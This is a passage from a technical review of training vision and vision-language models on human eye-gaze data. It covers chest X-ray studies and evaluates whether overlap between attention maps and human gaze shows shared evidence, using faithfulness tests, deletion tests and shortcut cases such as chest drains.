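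The loose guide gave the best accuracy after the first stage, 1.1 percentage points above training without gaze. But training without gaze improved the original model by 8.7 points, so most of GGR's gain came from learning the larger model's reasoning. The published margins of error come from testing each trained model three times. They don't show how much accuracy would vary if the researchers repeated the training, so the 1.1-point difference could be partly luck.

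GGR and the no-gaze model are the fairest pair to compare, because the larger model wrote the training text for both in a single step. For the two conditions that used either every fixation or selected ones, it first described each fixated place, then judged its relevance and finally wrote the reasoning. Some of GGR's advantage over those two conditions could come from its simpler procedure.

The researchers repeated the first stage with two other models, Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B. The loose guide again gave the highest accuracy, followed by selected fixations and then every fixation. They don't report results for either model trained without gaze, so these results support the ranking of the gaze methods but don't show that gaze itself helped.

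### Gaze from the wrong images

When the larger model had to explain every fixation, using fixations from the wrong trials lowered agreement from 1.04 bits to 0.01 but barely changed accuracy, which was 55.8% instead of 55.9%. The correct fixations therefore made this model's points more human-like without improving its answers overall. They raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points in counting, lowered it by 1.7 points in search, and made almost no difference for charts.

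Both models scored about eight points below the model trained without gaze. Having to write about every fixation seems to have lowered the scores, whether or not the fixations were from that image.

A shuffled version of the loose guide scored 63.4%, compared with 65.3% for GGR and 64.2% for the model without gaze. The 1.9-point gap between correct and shuffled fixations is better evidence that the content of the gaze helped than GGR's 1.1-point lead over the model without gaze, because both models' training text came from a process that included fixations. But the paper doesn't explain how this version was shuffled and gives no margin of error for its score.

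Agreement fell much less in this version, to 0.68 bits, close to the 0.71 bits of the model without gaze. In the loose-guide condition, the larger model had instructions to rely on the image if the fixations didn't fit it, so the model could ignore most of the misplaced fixations and choose sensible points itself.

A version of GGR trained only on the written reasoning reached 61.9% accuracy, and one trained only on the coordinates reached 58.6%. Training on both gave higher accuracy than either alone.

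### Equal accuracy, better evidence

After reinforcement learning, GGR and the model trained without gaze both scored 68.8% overall, so the small advantage in accuracy had disappeared. But GGR led by 2.3 percentage points on one of the two search benchmarks, and the no-gaze model led by 2.2 on the harder counting benchmark.

GGR still matched human gaze more closely, scoring 1.15 bits against 0.99 for the no-gaze model. Agreement had risen in both models even though this stage rewarded only correct answers and a valid format. The no-gaze model passed the 0.84 bits that GGR had reached through gaze training alone. A model can therefore learn to point at more of the places people look at just by getting better at the task.

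This doesn't always happen. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to the original model without first training it on written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55.5% to 66.7%, almost as high as that of the other two models. But its agreement with humans rose only from 0.46 to 0.60 bits, much lower than theirs.

The gaze-guided model was also better at pointing to evidence for its statements. For each of 1,500 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol judged one randomly chosen point from each model's reasoning and the claim attached to it. The image supported the claim and the point was on or near the right target in 74.9% of GGR's answers, compared with 70.5% of the no-gaze model's. Two people who checked 100 of these judgements agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol on 86% and 84% of them. This improvement may be useful to someone who wants to verify an answer, even though the answers are not correct more often.

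The two models also differed in their written reasoning. The no-gaze model checked its results 25.7 percentage points more often than the original model, while GGR did so slightly less often than the original. GGR was more likely to divide a task into parts and to use landmarks to navigate the image. The researchers conclude that GGR explores more before answering, whereas the no-gaze model reaches an answer quickly and then focuses on checking it.

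### How a gaze loss works

GGR learned from text a larger model had written using gaze as a guide. Researchers can also build gaze directly into a network's training error, or loss. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* does this with the REFLACX recordings.

The researchers made a gaze map for each abnormality a radiologist mentioned. They used the fixations from up to 1.5 seconds before the sentence mentioning it until the last mention of the abnormality in that sentence. They scaled each map to a peak of 1 and reduced it to a 32 × 32 grid. The cells above 0.15 formed the target region $B$, where the network should find the abnormality.

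The network estimates a probability $p_j$ that the abnormality is visible in grid cell $j$. It combines these into one probability for the whole X-ray:

$$C=1-\prod_j(1-p_j)$$

This probability is high if at least one cell is confident. For an X-ray that has the abnormality but no gaze recording, the loss is $-\log C$, so the network can succeed by finding evidence anywhere. If there is a gaze recording, the loss is instead

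$$L_{\text{gaze}}=-\log\left(\prod_{j\in B}p_j\prod_{j\notin B}(1-p_j)\right)$$

To make this loss small, the network has to give high probabilities inside the target region and low ones outside it.

Suppose an X-ray is divided into four cells, and the radiologist looked at the lower left one while describing fluid. One network gives that cell a probability of 0.2, the lower right cell 0.7 and each upper cell 0.1. A second network gives the lower left cell 0.7, the lower right cell 0.2 and each upper cell 0.1.

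| | Network that favours the wrong cell | Network that favours the right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of fluid in the X-ray | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Loss from the label alone | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Loss with gaze | 3.02 | 0.79 |

Both networks assign the same probability to fluid on the X-ray, so the loss computed from the label is the same for both. The gaze loss is much lower for the second network. Training on gaze can therefore lead a network to base the same diagnosis on a better part of the image.

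The full method also adds a second output, a decoder that produces a detailed map for each abnormality. A separate loss compares this map with the gaze map pixel by pixel. X-rays without gaze recordings contribute to training only through their labels.

### Better localization without better diagnosis

The researchers trained their networks on 187,519 X-rays with labels only and 1,724 with gaze. For comparison, they trained one version without the gaze and another with ellipses that radiologists had drawn around the abnormalities. They trained each version five times and tested it on other X-rays, measuring diagnosis by AUC and localization by IoU with the ellipses.

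| Training | AUC | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.767 | 0.201 |
| Labels and a gaze map for each abnormality | 0.765 | 0.256 |
| Labels and hand-drawn ellipses | 0.765 | 0.335 |

Gaze clearly improved localization, and the confidence intervals for the three IoU scores do not overlap. Neither gaze nor the ellipses improved diagnosis. All three models had the same network design and training settings, so the gain in localization can be credited to the gaze together with the dictation that linked it to each abnormality.

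The dictation was essential. When the researchers used a single gaze map of the whole reading for every abnormality, IoU was 0.194, no better than with labels alone. Training on such a map teaches the network to look for fluid, a fracture and an enlarged heart in the same places.

Gaze recordings were also much less informative than drawn ellipses. Training with only 15% of the ellipses gave an IoU of 0.257, about the same as training with all the gaze data, so one X-ray with ellipses was worth roughly seven with gaze. Gaze could still be cheaper to collect if hospitals recorded it during ordinary work.

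The benefit depended on the abnormality. Gaze raised IoU from 0.245 to 0.335 for atelectasis, and for lung lesions it worked about as well as the ellipses. It did not help with an enlarged heart, where IoU was 0.379 with gaze, 0.386 without it and 0.747 with the ellipses, probably because radiologists can judge the heart's size from its borders, whereas the ellipse covers all of it. Gaze did not help with pneumothorax or fractures either.

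The higher IoU doesn't show that the diagnosis relied on better evidence. The researchers scored each version on whichever type of map had worked best in earlier tests. This was the decoder's map for the gaze-trained network and the grid that determines the diagnosis for the version without gaze. The decoder learns to reproduce gaze maps, but the diagnosis doesn't use its output. The decoder could therefore show a radiologist where the abnormality is while the network bases its diagnosis partly on something else.

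When the researchers applied the same method to the 1,064 X-rays read by the single radiologist in the dataset of Karargyris and colleagues, localization was about the same as with labels alone. They suggest that their choices may have suited only some of the five REFLACX readers, that the other dataset was too small, or that its slower eye tracker was too different. Adding a term that pushed class activation maps towards the gaze maps, as in earlier work on osteoarthritis, did not help either.

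Karargyris and colleagues had found that gaze training improved classification. One possible explanation for the different result is that a network trained on almost 190,000 labelled X-rays has already learned most of what gaze data could add about diagnosis.

### A classifier trained on gaze and dictation

In *Eyes on the Image*, Riju, Joy and colleagues (2025) report that training on gaze improved diagnosis as well as agreement. They combined the two public gaze datasets, trained a classifier for eight labels on 1,984 X-rays and tested it on 400. At test time, the classifier received only the X-ray.

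The gaze loss adds up four measures of mismatch between the model map and the gaze map: the squared difference at each pixel, the KL divergence, one minus the Pearson correlation, and the distance between the maps' centres of mass. It gives more weight to recordings with more fixations and better quality.

The researchers added information in steps. The table includes F1, which combines the share of the model's positive findings that are correct with the share of true findings it detects. A perfect score is 1.

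| Training data | AUC | F1 | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, labels and boxes around parts of the chest | 0.821 | 0.579 | 0.198 |
| Also dictation transcripts | 0.822 | 0.621 | 0.225 |
| Also fixations as an input | 0.834 | 0.629 | 0.265 |
| Also the gaze loss | 0.857 | 0.656 | 0.306 |

Riju and colleagues say in their abstract that fixation supervision raised F1 by 13.3%. That figure compares the last row with the first, so it includes the effect of the transcripts. The proper comparison without gaze is the second row, over which F1 rose by 0.035, or 5.6%. Adding the transcripts accounted for more than half of the total gain in F1, but adding gaze accounted for almost all of the gain in AUC.

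Even this smaller gain can't all be credited to gaze, because in the last step the researchers also added a loss that matches images with transcripts and enlarged the part of the model that processes fixations. They give no results from repeated training runs.

The F1 scores are also inconsistent. The conclusion gives an average F1 of 0.62 for the gaze-trained classifier instead of 0.656, and the precision and recall listed for each disease imply about 0.60. These differences are as large as the reported benefit of gaze, so the study is weak evidence that gaze improves diagnosis.

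The higher correlation with gaze is unsurprising because the loss rewards it directly. The researchers also don't correct for the average viewing pattern, which could account for some of the increase.

### CoGaze

Gaze recordings are scarce compared with ordinary X-rays and reports. In *Seeing Like Radiologists*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small number of recordings could still help a large model. They trained CoGaze on 240,422 chest X-ray images, of which only 1,711 (0.7%) had gaze recordings.

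The gaze loss in CoGaze trains the model to associate words such as "left pleural effusion" with the region the radiologist was looking at. For each passage of the radiologist's dictation, the model calculates how similar the text is to every patch of the X-ray. The loss penalizes differences between these similarities and the gaze map for the same passage. CoGaze doesn't need gaze data once it has been trained.

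The researchers then had the model write reports for new X-rays. Software extracted 14 findings from each generated report and each radiologist's report, and the F1 score measured how well the findings matched.

| Version | F1 for the findings |
|---|---|
| Trained only to match images with reports | 0.507 |
| Also the gaze loss | 0.522 |
| Full model, which also learns to classify diseases | 0.525 |
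| Full model with 10% of the gaze recordings | 0.507 |
| Full model with 1% of the gaze recordings | 0.489 |
| Full model with gaze maps reduced to on or off | 0.509 |
| Full model without patient information | 0.499 |

The first two rows directly compare the model with and without the gaze loss, which gives a gain of 0.015. But the gaze loss also introduces the radiologists' dictation, which the simpler version didn't receive, so the gain comes from gaze and dictation together. Training the model on the same dictation with gaze maps from the wrong X-rays would help separate the two effects.

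Liu and colleagues give no score for the full model without the gaze loss. They argue that even a small amount of gaze data is useful, because the full model's F1 rose steadily as they added recordings. But with 18 recordings, the full model scored 0.489, below the simplest version with no gaze data. With 182 recordings, it only matched that version. Training on so few recordings may have lowered the score, or another part of the full model may have lowered it until there was enough gaze data to compensate.

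How the model used gaze mattered about as much as whether it used gaze. Replacing the graded gaze maps with on-or-off maps lowered F1 from 0.525 to 0.509, close to the score without gaze. Another version of the loss, based on IoU, gave 0.503. These versions had the same recordings and dictation, so the dictation alone can't explain why the graded maps worked better. Removing patient information, such as symptoms and medical history, lowered F1 by 0.026, more than removing the gaze loss did.

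### GazeX

GazeX, from Lee and colleagues, relies much more heavily on gaze. It is a two-billion-parameter vision-language model based on Qwen2-VL. The researchers clustered the fixations in 2,442 REFLACX recordings and turned them into short videos that show where a radiologist looked for each finding and in what order.

The model learned from three tasks. In the first, it had to locate the gaze clusters that matched a given finding. In the second, it learned to follow the radiologist's gaze across the X-ray. In the third, it had to put the shuffled video frames back in order. This shuffling was part of the training, not a control.

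GazeX learned to predict radiologists' gaze fairly well. The positions of its predicted gaze clusters correlated with the real ones at 0.63 both horizontally and vertically, compared with 0.44 and 0.37 for Qwen2-VL. However, the researchers had also trained Qwen2-VL on boxes taken from the gaze clusters, because it couldn't otherwise locate individual findings. Since both models were trained on gaze data, the comparison shows only the benefit of GazeX's additional gaze exercises.

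The preprint also describes versions of GazeX that were each trained without one of the three exercises. All of them wrote less accurate reports, and accuracy fell most without the exercises on the path and the order, which suggests that the sequence of fixations was useful. But each exercise also trains the model on chest X-rays and radiologists' descriptions, so removing one takes away more than gaze data. A version trained on the same exercises with shuffled gaze clusters would be a better comparison.

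Lee and colleagues report an F1 of 0.460 for GazeX's MIMIC-CXR reports, using the same labelling software as the CoGaze study. In the results Liu and colleagues collected, two models trained without gaze scored 0.505 on this dataset. The studies may have averaged the 14 findings differently, so the ranking is uncertain, but a model clearly doesn't need gaze training to reach this level.

GazeX also answered 65.1% of questions about chest X-rays correctly, the best overall result in its comparison. Several of the models it beat had not been trained on that set of questions, and the models also differed in size and other training data. GazeX may well have benefited from gaze, but its scores on reports and questions don't show by how much.

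## Whether overlap shows that the model uses the same evidence

When a model map matches people's gaze, it is tempting to conclude that the model and the people used the same evidence. Harvard Medical School describes the everyday version of this idea in radiology, where clinicians use heat maps to check whether a tool is "correctly focusing only on the relevant pieces" of an image. The conclusion rests on three premises:

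- The gaze map shows what the person relied on.
- The model map shows what the model relied on.
- A person and a model that rely on the same place rely on the same evidence.

Any of these can be false even when the agreement score is high.

### What people rely on

People can look at something without using it, as radiologists do when they look straight at a nodule and fail to report it. They can also use information they don't look at directly, such as the general layout of a scene. Müller and colleagues add that people rarely fixate plain areas of sand or sky, so a gaze map of a desert photograph leaves out much of what identifies the desert.

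The premise is more likely to hold when the task depends on fine detail. People can't read a small sign or trace the thin edge of a collapsed lung without looking at or near it. The masking test for VQA-MHUG also supports the premise, because the areas people had looked at usually contained enough evidence for an answer. The viewers may have used only part of that evidence, however.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

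A model map is faithful to the degree that it shows what determined the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it looks reasonable to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge believes it shows why a program predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

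Jacovi and Goldberg recommend testing faithfulness without relying on either human judgments of the explanation or human-provided correct answers. People can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, because they don't know how the model reached its output. A faithful map also has to explain the model's mistakes. If a classifier calls a healthy X-ray diseased because of a shadow at the edge of the film, a faithful map marks the shadow, even if no radiologist would. By this standard, agreement with gaze measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

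Training can make a map more plausible without making it faithful to the evidence the model uses. For example, the chest X-ray network had a decoder trained on gaze, but its diagnosis didn't use the decoder's output.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to misrepresent some decisions, because any explanation simplifies what the model did. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, instead of giving a single verdict.

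### Randomizing the network's weights

A faithful map has to depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps do by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and remaking the map at each stage. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't explain what the network learned.

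Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, although by one similarity measure Grad-CAM's maps changed as little as those of the methods that failed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning.

This result makes the comparison by Langlois and colleagues harder to interpret, because guided backpropagation maps matched people much better than Grad-CAM maps did in that study. Some of that agreement may come from the edges in the pictures rather than from what the networks had learned, since edges alone matched gaze fairly well in the captioning study by Christian and colleagues.

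*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends guided backpropagation by showing that the result of the randomization test depends on the task. If a picture contains one prominent object, even a random network's map may mark it, because there is little else to mark. The study used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked that object, and its maps differed clearly from a random network's.

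Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement. It shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but the marked region may still have had little effect on the output.

### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, even though the weights come from the network's own calculations. They tested models that classify text or answer questions about it. In one example, a model rated a film review as negative and gave most weight to the word "waste". They found a different set of weights that favoured the word "was" and left the prediction essentially unchanged. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

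They also compared the attention weights with the gradient for each word. The average rank correlation across datasets was only 0.08 to 0.47 for the more complex models, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler models that process each word separately before combining them. This is probably because the more complex models mix information between words before they compute attention, which also makes MCAN's weights hard to interpret.

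Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the parameters a model uses to compute its attention weights are learned together with the rest of the network. Replacing the weights by hand for one example therefore doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce the alternative weights. They also argued that attention is meant to provide one possible explanation, and that other explanations don't invalidate it.

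They then tested whether the models performed worse without learned attention weights. On one news dataset, equal weights for every word gave an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights, so experiments on that dataset provide little evidence about attention. On medical records of patients with and without diabetes, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

In another test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes records, this model scored 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. Their advantage over the alternative weights disappeared on a second medical dataset, where the scores were 0.931 and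 0.932.

These findings are compatible because attention weights can contain useful information about the input without identifying what determined a particular output. Concluding from overlap with gaze that a model used the same evidence as a person requires attention weights that do identify what determined the output. If quite different attention maps are compatible with the same answer, a match between one of them and a person's gaze is weak evidence about why the model gave that answer.

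### Deletion tests on vision-language models

A more direct test is to remove the region that a map marks and see whether the model's answer changes. Removing a random region of the same size provides a control, because any damage to a picture can change an answer.

*AnswerMap* (2026) applies this test to Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers divided each picture into 64 cells, greyed out the eight that a map ranked highest, and repeated questions that the model had answered correctly. Their own mapping method, also called AnswerMap, cuts the picture into horizontal and vertical bands and asks the model about each band separately. A cell scores high if both bands that cross it seem to contain what the question is about. The table shows how often the answer changed.

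| Region removed | Questions about written text | Questions about objects and relations |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weights | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Highest attention weights combined with gradients | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Highest scores when covering one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Highest AnswerMap scores | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |

For questions about objects, removing the region with the most attention had no more effect than removing a random one. The comparison may be somewhat biased against attention, because the researchers used the attention layer that performed best on a different task, finding an object from a description. The method of covering one cell at a time should also have an advantage, because it closely resembles the deletion test. Even so, an attention map from this model is poor evidence of what its answer depended on.

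Attention often collects in parts of the image unrelated to the question. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines "sinks", image patches outside the object in question that receive more than 100 times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly. In an image with 1,000 patches, one such sink receives more than a tenth of all the attention. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) finds that four vision-language models focus disproportionately on the border of the image, where people seldom look.

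Attention is a better guide to the evidence a model uses in some models. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a VLM with a component for finding relevant image regions. Masking the regions this component attended to most lowered accuracy on a visual search benchmark from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in three other VLMs, where masking the top 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. The concentration of attention had almost no correlation (0.001) with whether the answer was right, so a sharp map isn't a sign of a reliable answer.

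In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found that attention was a poor guide to which parts of a chest X-ray affected a VLM's answer. They hid patches of the X-rays one at a time to see which ones changed the answer. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma and for Qwen3-VL, the correlation between a patch's attention and its effect on the answer was slightly negative, from −0.050 to −0.168. Attention also overlapped with radiologists' boxes no more than with shifted or random boxes. No mapping method placed more than 22% of its total weight inside radiologists' outlines.

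Deletion tests have a blind spot of their own. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, consider the question "Is there a tennis racket?" A model may be able to guess the answer from the wording. Removing the racket then changes nothing, and a map that correctly marks the racket gets a bad score. They propose removing the marked parts of the image and the marked words of the question, separately and together. If $f$ is the model's confidence in its answer, the interaction is

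$$S=f_{\text{all}}-f_{\text{no region}}-f_{\text{no words}}+f_{\text{neither}}$$

If the model needs both the picture and the text, removing either reduces its confidence from 1 to 0, and $S=1-0-0+0=1$. If either is enough alone, $S=1-1-1+0=-1$. The formula therefore identifies answers that combine picture and text, but it gives a low score to an accurate map when either is enough alone.

Ky and colleagues applied this measure to three VLMs and found that a method that traces the output back through the attention layers ranked higher than newer methods designed for VLMs. *AnswerMap* also found that combining attention with gradients worked better than attention alone. The poor results for raw attention weights therefore don't extend to every method that uses attention.

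### Steering the heads that follow a description

Averaging attention over a whole model can hide a small but important part of it. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for attention heads that follow the part of a picture a vision-language model is describing, then changed where those heads attended.

They used strips of six comic panels, which make it easy to tell which part of the picture a description refers to. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in each panel in turn and recorded how much attention each of its 1,152 heads gave to every panel. If $A_{k,k}$ is a head's attention to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, its score is

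$$\text{gaze score}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{k,k}$$

A head scores high only if it attends strongly to the picture and its attention moves to the correct panel when the question changes. The researchers called the 100 highest-scoring heads, 8.7% of the total, "gaze heads". When the model described a whole strip, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text.

That pattern is only a correlation. To test whether the heads affected the description, Gandikota and Bau forced all of the heads' image attention onto one panel and asked the model about the main event in the strip. They did this for each panel of 500 new strips, and another AI model judged which panel each answer matched best.

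| Heads redirected | Answers that matched the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 other heads, chosen at random | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Chance was 16.7%. Redirecting every head made the output nonsensical, so the effect depended on redirecting only the right heads. When the researchers switched the target every 50 tokens (words or parts of words), the descriptions followed the new order closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

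The method also worked on ordinary photographs. When the researchers directed the heads to an object, the model named it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads. On the comics, three other families of VLMs scored 62.7% to 68.7%, but two LLaVA models scored 39.0% and 35.3%, and Bunny-3B scored 8.3%. The three weaker models were trained with fixed image encoders, which may explain the difference, but the researchers haven't tested this separately.

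Changing the attention changed the output, which is much better evidence than a match between two maps. It shows that these heads can control which region the model describes, but not which features the model uses there or whether the same heads determine a diagnosis. Despite the heads' name, the researchers identified them without any human gaze data, so we don't know how well they match people's fixations.

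*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) gives examples of the opposite intervention. When the researchers disabled 20 heads that attend to the object a phrase refers to, attention to the object largely disappeared, and the model drew its box in the wrong place.

### The same place but different evidence

Even if both maps are faithful, a person and a model can use different evidence in the same place. The best-known example in chest X-rays is the drain that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The drain removes air from the space around the lung, so it can lie in the region where a radiologist looks for the lung's edge. A classifier can learn to report a pneumothorax when it detects the drain.

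*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was present, and 80% of the pneumothoraces had one.

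| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not reported |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, depends on how common the cases are. Cases with drains were four times as common as those without, so the AUC figures are the fairer comparison. The classifier was least accurate on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and would benefit most from a correct diagnosis.

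The gap alone doesn't prove that the classifier used the drain, because the two groups could also differ in how visible the collapsed lung was. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence from another X-ray collection, in which pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women (p < 0.001). The difference was no longer significant when the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common.

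Classifiers can avoid using chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that first finds the lungs, then examines the patches most likely to show a pneumothorax. It performed about equally well with and without drains. Researchers still use this problem to test new remedies. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) deliberately used training sets in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain.

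Heat maps are often too coarse to reveal this kind of shortcut. A cell of a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM grid can cover almost 3 centimetres of a chest X-ray, so a drain and the edge of the lung 2 centimetres apart can fall in the same cell. A map from a classifier that uses the drain could then match a radiologist's gaze as closely as a map from one that uses the lung's edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues didn't compare maps with gaze, so how often this happens is unknown.

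A shared location narrows down what evidence the model could be using. A classifier whose output depends on the upper left lung isn't relying on a hospital marker in the opposite corner. But even this conclusion is less secure when the map comes from deep inside a VLM. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the vectors for the background, as well as those for the objects, carry information about the objects' left-to-right order. If a model map highlights a patch of empty wall, that patch may therefore represent information about a nearby object.

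A model can also attend to the right evidence but use it incorrectly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that VLMs often attend to the relevant part of the input but answer incorrectly. In examples from *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a model attends to the right object but describes it with the wrong attribute.

### When low overlap is a warning

Low overlap doesn't show that a model uses bad evidence, just as high overlap doesn't show that it uses the same evidence as people. The mismatch may come from attention sinks, from fixations people made while searching, or from the choice of map, as in Zhang's comparison of named places with attention weights. A model may also use different evidence that is just as good, such as the surface of a tennis court instead of the player.

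Treating every mismatch as a fault has a drawback. Müller and colleagues cite evidence that people may lose trust in a network that uses areas they find senseless, even if it performs just as well.

A mismatch deserves attention when the marked area has no sensible connection to the answer and the same pattern appears in many images. Müller and colleagues mention networks that classified skin diseases partly by the presence of fingers or lips, and others that miss cows on a beach and report sheep on empty green hills because they rely on the usual background. Such cues can work well on images like the training data and fail elsewhere.

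Researchers can check a suspected shortcut by testing the model on images where the cue and the correct answer don't go together, such as untreated pneumothoraces or cows on a beach. If accuracy drops sharply, the mismatch between human gaze and the model's attention map pointed to a real problem.

One map is a poor basis for this judgement. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* quotes Saporta and colleagues, who concluded that such maps aren't yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Maps can also miss a shortcut entirely. The radiologist who found the drain problem did so by reviewing the classifier's errors, without using a heat map.

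### Changing the evidence for people and models

Researchers can test whether a person and a model use the same evidence by changing what is in the shared region and checking whether both change their answers. In the chest drain example, they would take X-rays on which the gaze map and the model map overlap and edit each one in several ways. Each radiologist would see only one version of each X-ray, so that memory of another version couldn't affect the answer. The model would receive every version.

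The table shows the answers to expect when the question is whether a pneumothorax is visible.

| Version of the X-ray | Radiologist | Model that uses the lung | Model that uses the drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with collapsed lung and drain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drain removed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lung made to look normal, drain kept | No | No | Yes |
| Whole region covered | No | No | No |
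| Unrelated region edited | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Covering the whole region hides both the lung and the drain, so it doesn't distinguish the two models. Changing only the lung or only the drain can distinguish them. The unrelated edit checks whether the model reacts to any edit, regardless of what was changed.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. Sharma and colleagues covered the relevant part of the chest with black pixels and counted how often VLMs still reported the finding. A model that still reports it must be relying on something else, such as another part of the image or what is common in written reports. But they tested only models this way, and the black area could hide several kinds of evidence at once. Wen and colleagues came closer because they included people as well as models, but they removed whole objects from everyday scenes.

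The wording of the question matters. Radiologists know what a drain is for, so if they are asked whether the patient has had a pneumothorax, the drain is good evidence for them too. The edits also have to look realistic, or radiologists and models may respond to signs of tampering.

Redundant evidence is harder to test for. A model that uses both the lung and the drain may keep its answer when either one is removed, so researchers would need to remove them separately and together, and compare changes in the model's confidence as well as its final answers.
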